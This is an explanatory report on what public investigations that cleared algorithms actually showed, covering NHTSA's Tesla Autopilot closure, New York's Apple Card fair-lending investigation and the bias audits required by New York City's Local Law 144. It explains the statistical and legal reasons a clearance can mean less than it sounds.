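# What investigations that cleared algorithms show about the evidence an AI audit needs

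## What it means for an investigation to clear an algorithm

Banks, employers, universities and government departments use algorithms to make or guide decisions about people, such as whom to lend to, whom to interview and whose benefit claim to check. An algorithm here means any automated procedure, from a short formula to a large machine-learning model, that turns data into a score, a decision or an action. When people accuse an algorithm of being unfair or dangerous, a public body sometimes investigates. Some investigations end in a clearance, which is a public conclusion that the investigator found no violation, no evidence of harm or no reason to act. The dispute sometimes continues after a clearance.

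Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, is an example. In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a tractor trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2017. The closing document, *ODI Resume* (2017), reports that NHTSA identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or of the car's automatic emergency brakes. It also states that closing the file was not a finding that no safety-related defect existed. Journalists left out this qualification in headlines such as BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Cleared In Fatal Autopilot Crash Investigation*. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected that NHTSA had "wrongly accepted Tesla's line", and in a later investigation NHTSA itself judged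 Autopilot's controls and warnings insufficient in certain circumstances. The later judgment does not by itself make the first one false, because NHTSA had not claimed in 2017 to have shown that the system was free of defects, even though headlines implied it had.

### Four findings that "cleared" can cover

The most informative kind of clearance rests on a measurement. Suppose a regulator obtains 200,000 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and finds that the lender approved 61.2 percent of the men and 60.9 percent of the women. With so many applications, the true gap probably lies between 0.1 of a point in the women's favour and 0.7 of a point in the men's. If the regulator decided beforehand that a gap under two points was too small to matter (statisticians call this an equivalence test), it can report that it measured the gap and showed it to be small, and anyone who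 disagrees has to challenge the data or the two-point limit.

Finding no statistically significant difference can be much weaker evidence than showing that there is no difference, though the two sound alike. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large, by convention less than one time in twenty. Suppose an auditor has records of 40 men and 40 women whose CVs went through a screening tool, and the tool passed 20 of the men (50 percent) and 14 of the women (35 percent). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about one in six such samples, so the auditor reports no significant difference. The records are consistent with a tool that treats men and women alike, but also with one that cuts women's chances of passing by nearly a third. The sample is too small to give the test enough statistical power (the ability to detect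 a real difference) to tell which.

Some investigations clear an algorithm because the investigator asks questions and sees nothing wrong in the answers. For example, a housing regulator might write to landlords who use a tenant-scoring program, learn that a member of staff reviews every rejection, and close the inquiry without anyone having counted whom the landlords rejected. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ran an inquiry of roughly this kind into algorithms in welfare and social care. According to the ICO's *Inquiry Closure Record*, staff questioned technology suppliers first, then local authorities and central government, and reviewed each response. They found no evidence to support the concerns about discrimination and bias, and recorded that the inquiry had not required the office's regulatory powers. The ICO's public statement, *Addressing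 concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*, also reported no evidence of any harm or financial detriment to claimants. Such a finding depends on what the people answering know, because even an honest supplier can't report a racial disparity if it has never compared outcomes by race.

Finally, an agency may close a case without testing anything. Suppose a worker complains that a supermarket's scheduling software gives older staff fewer shifts. Before anyone requests the shift records, the labour agency stops pursuing complaints of that type, and the supermarket announces that the case is over. Something similar happened in the United States in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal job-discrimination agency, told staff in an internal memo to close, with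 limited exceptions, every pending complaint based solely on unintentional discrimination. The National Law Review adds that staff were to enter "other" as the reason for closure.

The EEOC changed its ordinary closing letter to discourage people from reading a closure as a clearance. In the old wording, which the law firm Jackson Lewis compares with the new, the agency told both sides that, "based on its investigation", it could not conclude that the information established a violation. In the new wording, from the EEOC's *Dismissal and Notice of Rights* (2020), the agency makes no determination about what further investigation would establish, states that "this does not mean the claims have no merit", and does not certify that the employer complies with the law.

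Real investigations often mix these kinds of work. NHTSA tested the Tesla's brakes on a track, asked a dozen carmakers about theirs, and closed the investigation with its caveat attached. Readers therefore have to check which kind of work supports each statement in a clearance.

### Who investigates, and what they can see

Regulators usually have the strongest powers to obtain evidence. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, sets out their powers. The competition authority can require a business to hand over data and code and can compel individuals to attend interviews. The financial regulator can commission an expert report on a firm, and the data protection regulator, the ICO, can run tests on site and recover evidence. American agencies can subpoena data. These powers do not guarantee good evidence. *Bridging Research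 Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 US legal actions and observes that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they documented their systems poorly or because they chose to withhold information.

An ombudsman handles complaints about public bodies or, in some sectors, companies. Most can demand documents and question officials. They assess whether an organisation behaved properly and usually recommend a remedy, which the organisation may decline. Equality bodies promote discrimination law and in some countries enforce it. Some can only give an opinion on a complaint, while the EEOC can take an employer to court. Public auditors, such as the UK's National Audit Office, have wide access to government records and report to the legislature on how well departments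 run their programmes. They do not normally decide individual complaints.

A hired auditor works for the auditee, the organisation whose system is under examination, and generally sees what the contract provides. People in the auditing industry told the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum that they feared a "wild west", because anyone could enter the market without proof of quality. Academics and journalists mostly have no inside access and work from a system's outputs. People who dispute a clearance therefore often cannot see the data on which it rests.

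Access also limits how deeply auditors can examine a system. The forum distinguishes governance audits, which check policies and paperwork, from empirical audits, which compare a system's inputs with its outputs, and technical audits, which examine the code, data and training method. An empirical audit can reveal unequal outcomes without revealing their cause, and a governance audit can find every policy in order even if nobody has examined the outcomes.

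### Breaking a rule and failing a criterion

A legal investigation examines whether someone broke a rule. The rule determines which facts are relevant, and the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, carried out by someone who did not build it. The criteria may be stricter or looser than the law.

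In NHTSA's brake tests, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided a collision in most of the rear-end scenarios, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path, which was the situation in the fatal crash under investigation. NHTSA still found no defect, because no carmaker it surveyed had designed its brakes to handle crossing traffic. An auditor whose criteria included stopping for a crossing truck would have failed both cars on the same evidence.

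Choosing one's own criteria has a different weakness. The forum argues that if auditors have no commonly agreed standards, an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Assurance here means the confidence that the evidence justifies in the conclusion.

Both kinds of examination have a scope, meaning the systems, period, questions and harms they cover. NHTSA's investigation did not cover the name "Autopilot", which regulators elsewhere had criticised. Simpson's objection was partly about Tesla's "aggressive marketing". The agency and Simpson could both have been right on that point, because they were answering different questions.

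### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Many accusations against algorithms concern discrimination, and American law recognises two main forms of it. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, race or age on which the law forbids discrimination. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) gives an example from before the 1970s, when lenders typically required women seeking credit to have a male co-signer.

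Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule produces worse outcomes for a protected group without sufficient justification. European law calls a similar concept indirect discrimination. Benesch (2025), a law firm's client note, gives the example of a prison that set a minimum height and weight for its staff. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men, and in 1977 the US Supreme Court held that it violated employment law.

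Unequal numbers alone do not prove disparate impact. As Chien and colleagues explain, the defendant can argue that the practice is a business necessity, a defence that fails if the other side shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve similar ends. There is also more than one way to test for a disparity. Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule of thumb, one group's selection rate is substantially different from another's if it is less than 80 percent of the other's rate. Courts also consider statistical significance and, generally, whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice. The invented CV tool above passed women at 70 percent of the men's rate, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is not statistically significant, so two investigators could report opposite results from the same 80 records without either making an arithmetical mistake.

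A finding of "no violation" therefore depends on the law as well as on the algorithm, and in the United States the law is in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, took the position for the first time that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The effective date was 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims. Two organisations sued the CFPB in October, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). In employment law, by contrast, workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves,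 whatever the EEOC chooses to investigate, according to Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025).

A lender might use a neutral rule that turns away more women than men for no good business reason. A CFPB examiner could have called that a violation under the old regulation but cannot under the new one, even though the lender's code is the same.

### Proxies, and why deleting a characteristic settles little

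Companies often answer an accusation of bias by saying that their model is never given a person's sex or race. If true, this rules out the most direct kind of disparate treatment, but outcomes could still differ by sex or race.

A model that does not use a characteristic directly may still use a proxy, which is a variable that carries information about that characteristic. For example, a car insurer that never asks a driver's age can estimate it by asking what year the driver passed the test. Investigators also use proxies when a company has no record of its customers' race, which they can estimate from surnames and addresses combined with census data. Chien and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements provides for this method. A model with the same inputs may also be able to estimate race.

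Outcomes can also differ between groups when the model uses only variables with an obvious business purpose. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with five years of unbroken employment and nobody else. If 70 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women qualify, because more of the women have taken time away from work to raise children, the lender approves men at a higher rate without knowing anyone's sex. If an investigator then compares only men and women with the same employment record, the gap disappears, because the lender treats them alike. Both results are correct. The matched comparison helps show whether the lender holds women to a different standard, and the overall comparison helps show whether the standard itself excludes a larger share of women. Neither comparison shows whether the lender has a good enough reason for the standard.

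Credit histories are an example of this problem. The New York State Department of Financial Services notes that payday lenders typically don't report the loans that customers repay, while unpaid payday loans often appear on credit reports. People with little access to ordinary banks, who tend to belong to communities of colour, can therefore damage their scores by defaulting but gain nothing by repaying. The department explains that a lender can lawfully use the resulting scores and still pass on the effects of past discrimination.

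Deleting the characteristic also creates a practical problem if the company removes it from its records as well as from the model. Chien and colleagues describe a 2007 settlement over allegedly discriminatory insurance premiums in which the insurer, Allstate, had no information on its policyholders' race, so the parties could not identify the people to notify. To learn whether outcomes differ between groups, somebody has to know or estimate who belongs to which group and then count the outcomes in each.

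### The choice of cases

This report compares seven investigations that cleared algorithms. They concern the credit limits on Apple's payment card, hiring tools in New York City, a British model for detecting benefit fraud, Australia's automated welfare debts, exam software at a Dutch university, the Autosteer function of Tesla's Autopilot, and a chatbot from the social media company Snap. In each case, an official body issued a reassuring finding, and somebody later disputed it in a way that left a public record.

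This method of selection excludes clearances that nobody challenged, so the seven clearances cannot show how often investigators are wrong or how often the public accepts their findings. They do let readers compare the evidence behind each finding with the evidence that came later. A dispute does not count against a finding, since people may keep distrusting a sound investigation or accept a careless one.

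## Apple Card credit limits and the New York regulator's 2021 report

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched Apple Card, a credit card that customers manage from their iPhones, in August 2019. Goldman decided who could have a card and how much each customer could borrow, although advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". On 7 November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began complaining on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where most of what either spouse earns belongs to both. Hansson said his wife had the better credit score, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. A customer service agent could not explain the difference in limits to him.

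A co-founder of Apple tweeted that he too had received much better terms than his wife, although they shared accounts and assets. Within days Goldman reviewed both women's files again and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before appealing a credit decision.

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which enforces federal and state fair lending law and supervises Goldman's New York-chartered bank, investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. According to a note by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2021), the department reported on 23 March 2021 that it had found no evidence of sex discrimination in the card's underwriting, which is how a lender decides whom to accept and on what terms.

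### What the department examined

Staff read several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, met their representatives, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. On disparate treatment, they found no policy of giving women lower limits and nothing to suggest that the bank intentionally judged women and men by different standards.

To test for disparate impact, a specialist unit that regularly examines New York's state-chartered banks ran a regression analysis on Goldman's underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data covered applications from the card's launch to the first complaints, before Goldman could have changed anything in response to the publicity. The department reported that the analysis "did not bear out violations of fair lending laws" and that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar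 outcomes.

The department also asked Goldman to explain its decision on every person who had sent the department a discrimination complaint. The bank could name the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, income, existing debt or missed payments. The decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy, and none of the factors was unlawful.

Hansson's wife was probably not among the 400,000 New York applicants, because Hansson said the couple lived in a community property state, and the department mentions in a footnote that New York is not one. The department did not publish Goldman's reason for her original limit. Goldman may have raised the limit because the first decision was a mistake, or because it wanted the bad publicity to stop. The finding about New York applicants could be right in either case.

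### Comparing women and men with the same credit record

Regression estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic while holding others, called controls, fixed. Suppose a bank has 1,000 women and 1,000 men as cardholders and sets their credit limits based only on the length of their credit history.

| Length of credit history | Limit | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under ten years | $4,000 | 700 | 400 |
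| Ten years or more | $14,000 | 300 | 600 |
| Average limit | | $7,000 | $10,000 |

A regression that includes only sex gives this result, where "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

limit = $10,000 − $3,000 × woman

The −$3,000 is the coefficient on sex, and here it is simply the difference between the two averages. An analyst who then controls for credit history, with "long history" equal to 1 for ten years or more, gets:

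limit = $4,000 + $10,000 × long history + $0 × woman

The coefficient on sex has fallen to zero because women and men in the same row of the table have the same limit. The zero is informative because if the bank had given women with long histories $13,000 instead of $14,000, the coefficient would have been about −$440, and an analyst with enough data would have noticed. A real analysis has many more controls and never fits this neatly, but it works the same way.

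The bank in the example has a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment. Lenders may offer different terms to people whose creditworthiness objectively differs, and a long record of repayment helps predict whether someone will repay. A charge of disparate impact starts from the $3,000 gap, which the bank then has to justify. The federal regulation in force in 2021 took its test of business need and less discriminatory alternatives from employment law, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers. If a model that also counted rent payments predicted default just as well and cut the gap to $1,500, the bank might lose, but the regression does not show whether such a model exists.

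A bank might give a wife with eight years of credit history a $4,000 credit limit and her husband, who has fifteen years, a $14,000 limit. They pay their bills from the same account, and her record may be shorter only because they put the mortgage in his name. The bank can truthfully tell her that a man with eight years of history would also have received $4,000. That doesn't answer her complaint that the bank's way of measuring risk ignores most of what she and her husband do with their money. Hansson made a similar point to Bloomberg in 2019, saying that the discrimination lay in the outcome and not in the intent, as Banking Dive reported.

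### What the department did not publish

The department's report is 18 pages long and covers the regression in a few sentences. It contains no coefficients, no list of control variables and no approval rates or average limits for women and men before controls. It also does not state how the analysts determined applicants' sex, or whether they tested approvals, credit limits, interest rates or all of these.

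The coefficients matter because "similar" could describe gaps of many sizes. Suppose Goldman had approved 100,000 women and 100,000 men, and individual limits typically differed from the average by $8,000. The analysts could then have measured the average gap to within about $70 either way. At that precision, almost any gap worth mentioning would be statistically significant, so the department must either have found almost no gap or have judged the gap too small to matter. Readers can't tell which, or how large a gap the department would have accepted.

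The choice of controls can also hide discrimination. For example, a bank might give every applicant an internal risk grade, lower the grade for purchases at maternity shops, and set credit limits by grade. An analyst who controls for the grade would find no gap between women's and men's limits, because the grade already reflects the discrimination. An analyst who controls instead for income, debts and missed payments would probably find it. The reasons Goldman gave for individual decisions suggest that the department had data like income and debts, but the department did not list what it used.

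Without the raw outcomes, readers cannot tell whether the controls accounted for a large gap or whether there was no gap to begin with. This is the most serious omission for disparate impact, because the legal argument starts with the overall difference. The department's published conclusion is about women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, which is closer to the question of disparate treatment. The department also did not report any search for a less discriminatory way of setting limits.

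Sex is hard to determine because lenders are not allowed to consider it and often have no record of it, as Black, Bogen and colleagues found in their interviews with people who test lending models (*The Fair Lending Model*, 2026). An analyst without a record might guess from first names. If the guesses were wrong for one woman in ten and one man in ten, the $3,000 gap in the example would appear as $2,400, so errors of this size would make a large gap look smaller but would not hide it.

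The report also has no separate result for married women, although the best-known complaints were about wives. If a bank gave wives credit limits $500 lower than comparable men and single women limits $500 higher, and there were equal numbers of wives and single women, the average gap between women and men would be zero.

These omissions don't suggest that the department was wrong. A rule that scored women lower would have been hard to miss in nearly 400,000 applications, and the same unit had found improper practices at other lenders the year before. The department's finding on disparate treatment is probably correct. Its finding on disparate impact may be too, but outsiders have to trust the department on that.

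### Spouses' records and the reasons lenders owe

The department replied to the couples that spouses who share their money often have different credit records. In the couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Someone who pays off one card in full every month can have a thinner record than someone who has repaid several kinds of loan. Income was less of an obstacle because the application form invited people to include money from someone else, such as a spouse.

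Apple Card's rules made these differences more visible. Couples often share a credit card by making one spouse an authorised user, who can spend on the account without a credit check. Apple Card did not allow this at the time, so each spouse had to apply separately and could then compare limits. Linda Lacewell, who headed the department, said people who rely on a spouse's account may wrongly believe they have the spouse's credit profile.

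This is a convincing explanation of why couples in general receive different limits. It explains Hansson's case less well if his wife did have the higher credit score, although lenders use several credit scores and weigh other factors.

The department was more critical of how the companies had treated their customers. Goldman could explain its decisions when a regulator asked, but it had left customers confused. Federal law, as the department described it, requires a lender to give reasons when it denies credit, but not for the amount or terms of the credit it grants, so a woman who received a twentieth of her husband's limit had no right to an explanation. The department thought a quicker way to appeal would have made customers feel more fairly treated. It also noted that Goldman had been under pressure to launch by a particular date and seemed unprepared for outcomes that would surprise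 people.

Giving reasons can also help customers find mistakes. The department cited a 2013 study by the Federal Trade Commission in which 5 percent of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. A cardholder who learns that missed payments lowered her limit can check whether she missed any. She still can't learn from her own file whether the policy disadvantages women as a group.

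During the investigation the companies introduced a programme called Path to Apple Card, which gives rejected applicants steps such as paying down debt. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. Apple's website also began to list the kinds of data that Goldman considers. Neither change gives approved customers the reasons for their limits. According to NCLC, the CFPB's 2026 changes to the lending regulation did not change the rules on notices to rejected applicants.

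### Reactions and later federal action

Goldman welcomed what its spokesman called the department's "conclusion of no fair lending violations". But the department warned that its finding did not disprove unequal access to credit, which it called a systemic problem, and argued that both credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed modernising. Hansson made his remark about outcomes in 2019, before the report, so he was not rejecting its result. The remark is evidence of what the investigation had to address.

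Federal regulators later penalised both companies over Apple Card for other reasons. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman found that, between August 2019 and at least December 2021, the bank failed to send about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 decisions on time, or at all, to customers who disputed charges. Goldman also reported hundreds of customers to credit agencies over sums still in dispute, and misled buyers of Apple devices about interest-free instalments. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

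Goldman had to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, and Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc*. The bureau ended its order against Apple in September 2025, after Apple had paid.

None of the violations the bureau listed against Goldman concerned sex discrimination or the setting of credit limits. The order is not a second clearance, however, because the bureau said its review covered marketing, offering and servicing, and it reported no test for discrimination. The order does support the New York department's account of a rushed launch. Goldman's contract allowed Apple to seek $25 million in damages for each 90-day delay Goldman caused, and four days before the launch Goldman's board heard that the system for handling disputes was "not fully ready".

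### How lenders test their own models

The department also cited Goldman's fair lending programme as a reason for confidence. The programme was meant to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model and prevent disparate impacts. How reassuring this is depends on what such programmes do. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists, and those at lenders covered by the law all described a dedicated fair lending team.

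The teams follow broadly similar steps. They first rate a model by how directly it affects customers. They then review its inputs for protected characteristics and close proxies, sometimes sorting the variables into green, yellow and red lists. They run a disparate impact test on the riskiest models, comparing outcomes between groups to see whether any gap is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Common measures, such as the ratio of two groups' approval rates, are raw comparisons of the kind missing from the New York report. If the gap exceeds the firm's own threshold, the team looks for a less discriminatory model, meaning one that performs about as well with a smaller gap.

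The lenders in these interviews could all truthfully tell a regulator that they had a fair lending programme, but they differed widely in how seriously they took the last step. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model, a method that several thought useless for complex systems. A few described building thousands of alternative models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1 or 2 percent of the best. One lawyer said that their bank often skipped the statistical test when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because staff were not sure what they would change.

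Even a thorough search for a fairer model may change nothing, because executives decide whether to adopt it. Some firms accept no loss of performance. One specialist said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in a standard measure of accuracy as meaningful. Another complained that firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Many interviewees described work that Black and colleagues call "defensive documentation", in which the team writes a justification for the regulator and leaves the model unchanged.

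Fear of disparate treatment claims also makes bias harder to fix. To keep race and sex out of their models, many lenders deny modellers access to demographic data and even to the test results. One engineer described modellers who would be told to change a model but not allowed to see what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, to stop them from inferring demographic information from repeated runs.

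The interviewees were not a representative sample. None came from a state regulator or a smaller lender, and some may have described their employers' work too kindly. But much of what they said was unflattering, which makes it easier to believe. They also described a system that works largely out of public view. Black and colleagues point out that confidential supervision encourages lenders to be candid with examiners but keeps outsiders from seeing the process. This confidentiality may explain why the New York department published so few figures, although publishing average limits for women and men would have revealed little about Goldman's formula.

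Interviewees agreed that visits from examiners did more to keep the testing going than the threat of lawsuits. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

### Disparate impact in lending in 2026

Federal examiners have since stopped asking for much of this work. After an executive order in April 2025, three federal regulators of banks and credit unions said they would no longer examine lenders for disparate impact, according to the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 it had also stopped and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

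The CFPB's new rule removes the old test of business need and less discriminatory alternatives. A neutral criterion now counts as discrimination only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the bureau expects the change to reduce lenders' costs but concedes that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

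Courts may overturn the rule, because it changes the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act but not the Act itself. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as prohibiting disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging the rule in federal court in Washington, and the October lawsuit that Rouzer announced is before a court in Massachusetts.

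On 22 April 2026, the day the CFPB published its rule, the New York department reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful under the state's statute, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies' fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026). If the Apple Card complaints arrived today, the department could investigate them on the same two grounds as in 2019.

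New Jersey has gone further and adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down in September. The association argues that lenders could comply only by taking race into account, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

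## Hiring tools in New York City: the same audits, two sets of findings

The Apple Card report left out the raw outcomes for women and men, which outsiders would have needed to check it. A 2021 New York City ordinance, Local Law 144, requires some employers to publish such figures about their hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

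The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which the Comptroller reported in December 2025. Both groups checked whether employers had followed the rules on auditing and publication. An employer can follow all of those rules while using a tool that rejects far more women than men, so neither count measures how fair the tools are.

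### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it applies only if the employer uses the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion that someone reached by other means. It covers using the software to screen out applicants at an early stage, but not to search a database of CVs for people to invite.

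Employers judge for themselves whether they give a score enough weight to require an audit. Suppose two banks buy the same software. One interviews whoever scores highest, and the other tells its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several. Only the first bank needs an audit. Wright and colleagues point out that a candidate could therefore encounter the same software at two employers but have the protection of an audit at only one.

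The employer, not the vendor that built the tool, must have it audited every year. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial stake in either. According to DCWP's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a vendor may still arrange the audit, and DCWP does not approve auditors.

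The employer must then post a summary on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the selection rate for each sex and race category, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

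Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so it doesn't stop an employer from using a tool whose audit shows a large disparity, though other laws against discrimination still apply. DCWP refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Audits need to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit could find no disparity in a tool that screened out everyone over 50.

### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

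The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews, so the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30. Men are the most selected group, so their impact ratio is 1.00, and the women's is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. A ratio below 0.80 fails the EEOC's four-fifths rule and is generally evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact is the usual term in employment law for unequal results that may support a disparate-impact claim. The tool would have had to select 32 women to reach 0.80.

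DCWP's rule includes example audits with invented figures. In one, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published such a table would have complied with the law.

Auditors must also calculate a ratio for each combination of sex and race, and in small groups a single decision can change the ratio a lot. In another example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, this exclusion removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

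Many tools score candidates without selecting or rejecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score in the sample. Employers often set a different cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43, but the employer does not have to publish it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 published bias audits, criticises the median for this reason and recommends reporting disparities across the whole range of scores.

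### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.83 (men) |
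| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50 (women) |
| Combined | 250 of 500 (50%) | 265 of 500 (53%) | 0.94 (men) |

At Employer B, the tool selects women at half the rate of men. Employer A has four times as many applicants, and its tool selects women at a higher rate than men, so women's selection rate is slightly higher in the combined figures. Employer B can post the combined table on its website and comply with the law.

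Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found this effect in real data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). They analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor whose software recommends candidates based on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers then examined each position separately, counting it as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant.

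Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6 percent) met this test. When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will meet it by chance, and a standard correction for this lowered the share to 10.6 percent. The corrected share was 16.7 percent for computing and mathematical positions and 3.1 percent for sales positions. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to positions with adverse impact against them.

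In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explained that a model might select too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced.

Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race, so the true rates could be different. But the researchers used the same records for the overall and separate figures, so missing data does not explain why the overall figures look better. The data also ends in 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, and covers employers in many places. The data therefore shows that pooling can hide adverse impact in practice, but not how often this happens in New York's published audits.

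Federal guidelines assess adverse impact one job at a time. DCWP modelled its impact ratio on those guidelines but did not require auditors to separate the jobs. Readers of the published audits usually cannot separate them either. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 percent of the audits, and they often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

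### Missing and invented data

In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. DCWP does not let auditors estimate the missing data, for instance from applicants' names.

Applicants whose sex or race is unknown can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio is 1.00. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27 percent, and the ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the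 unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

Auditors who have too few real records may use test data, which does not come from the tool's use on real candidates. DCWP sets no standards for test data. About 16 percent of the audit reports relied on it, and some auditors had filled it with randomly generated scores. Random scores favour no group on average, so an audit based on them will tend to look good however the tool treats real candidates.

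Even with these weaknesses, 53 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. Some auditors and vendors described the results more favourably than the data justified. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of candidates, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

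### One problem or 17

The Comptroller's staff examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023, when it began, to June 2025. They called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a note by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the staff's methods more fully. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Stricter enforcement would probably bring DCI more business, though it could also expose faults in DCI's own work.

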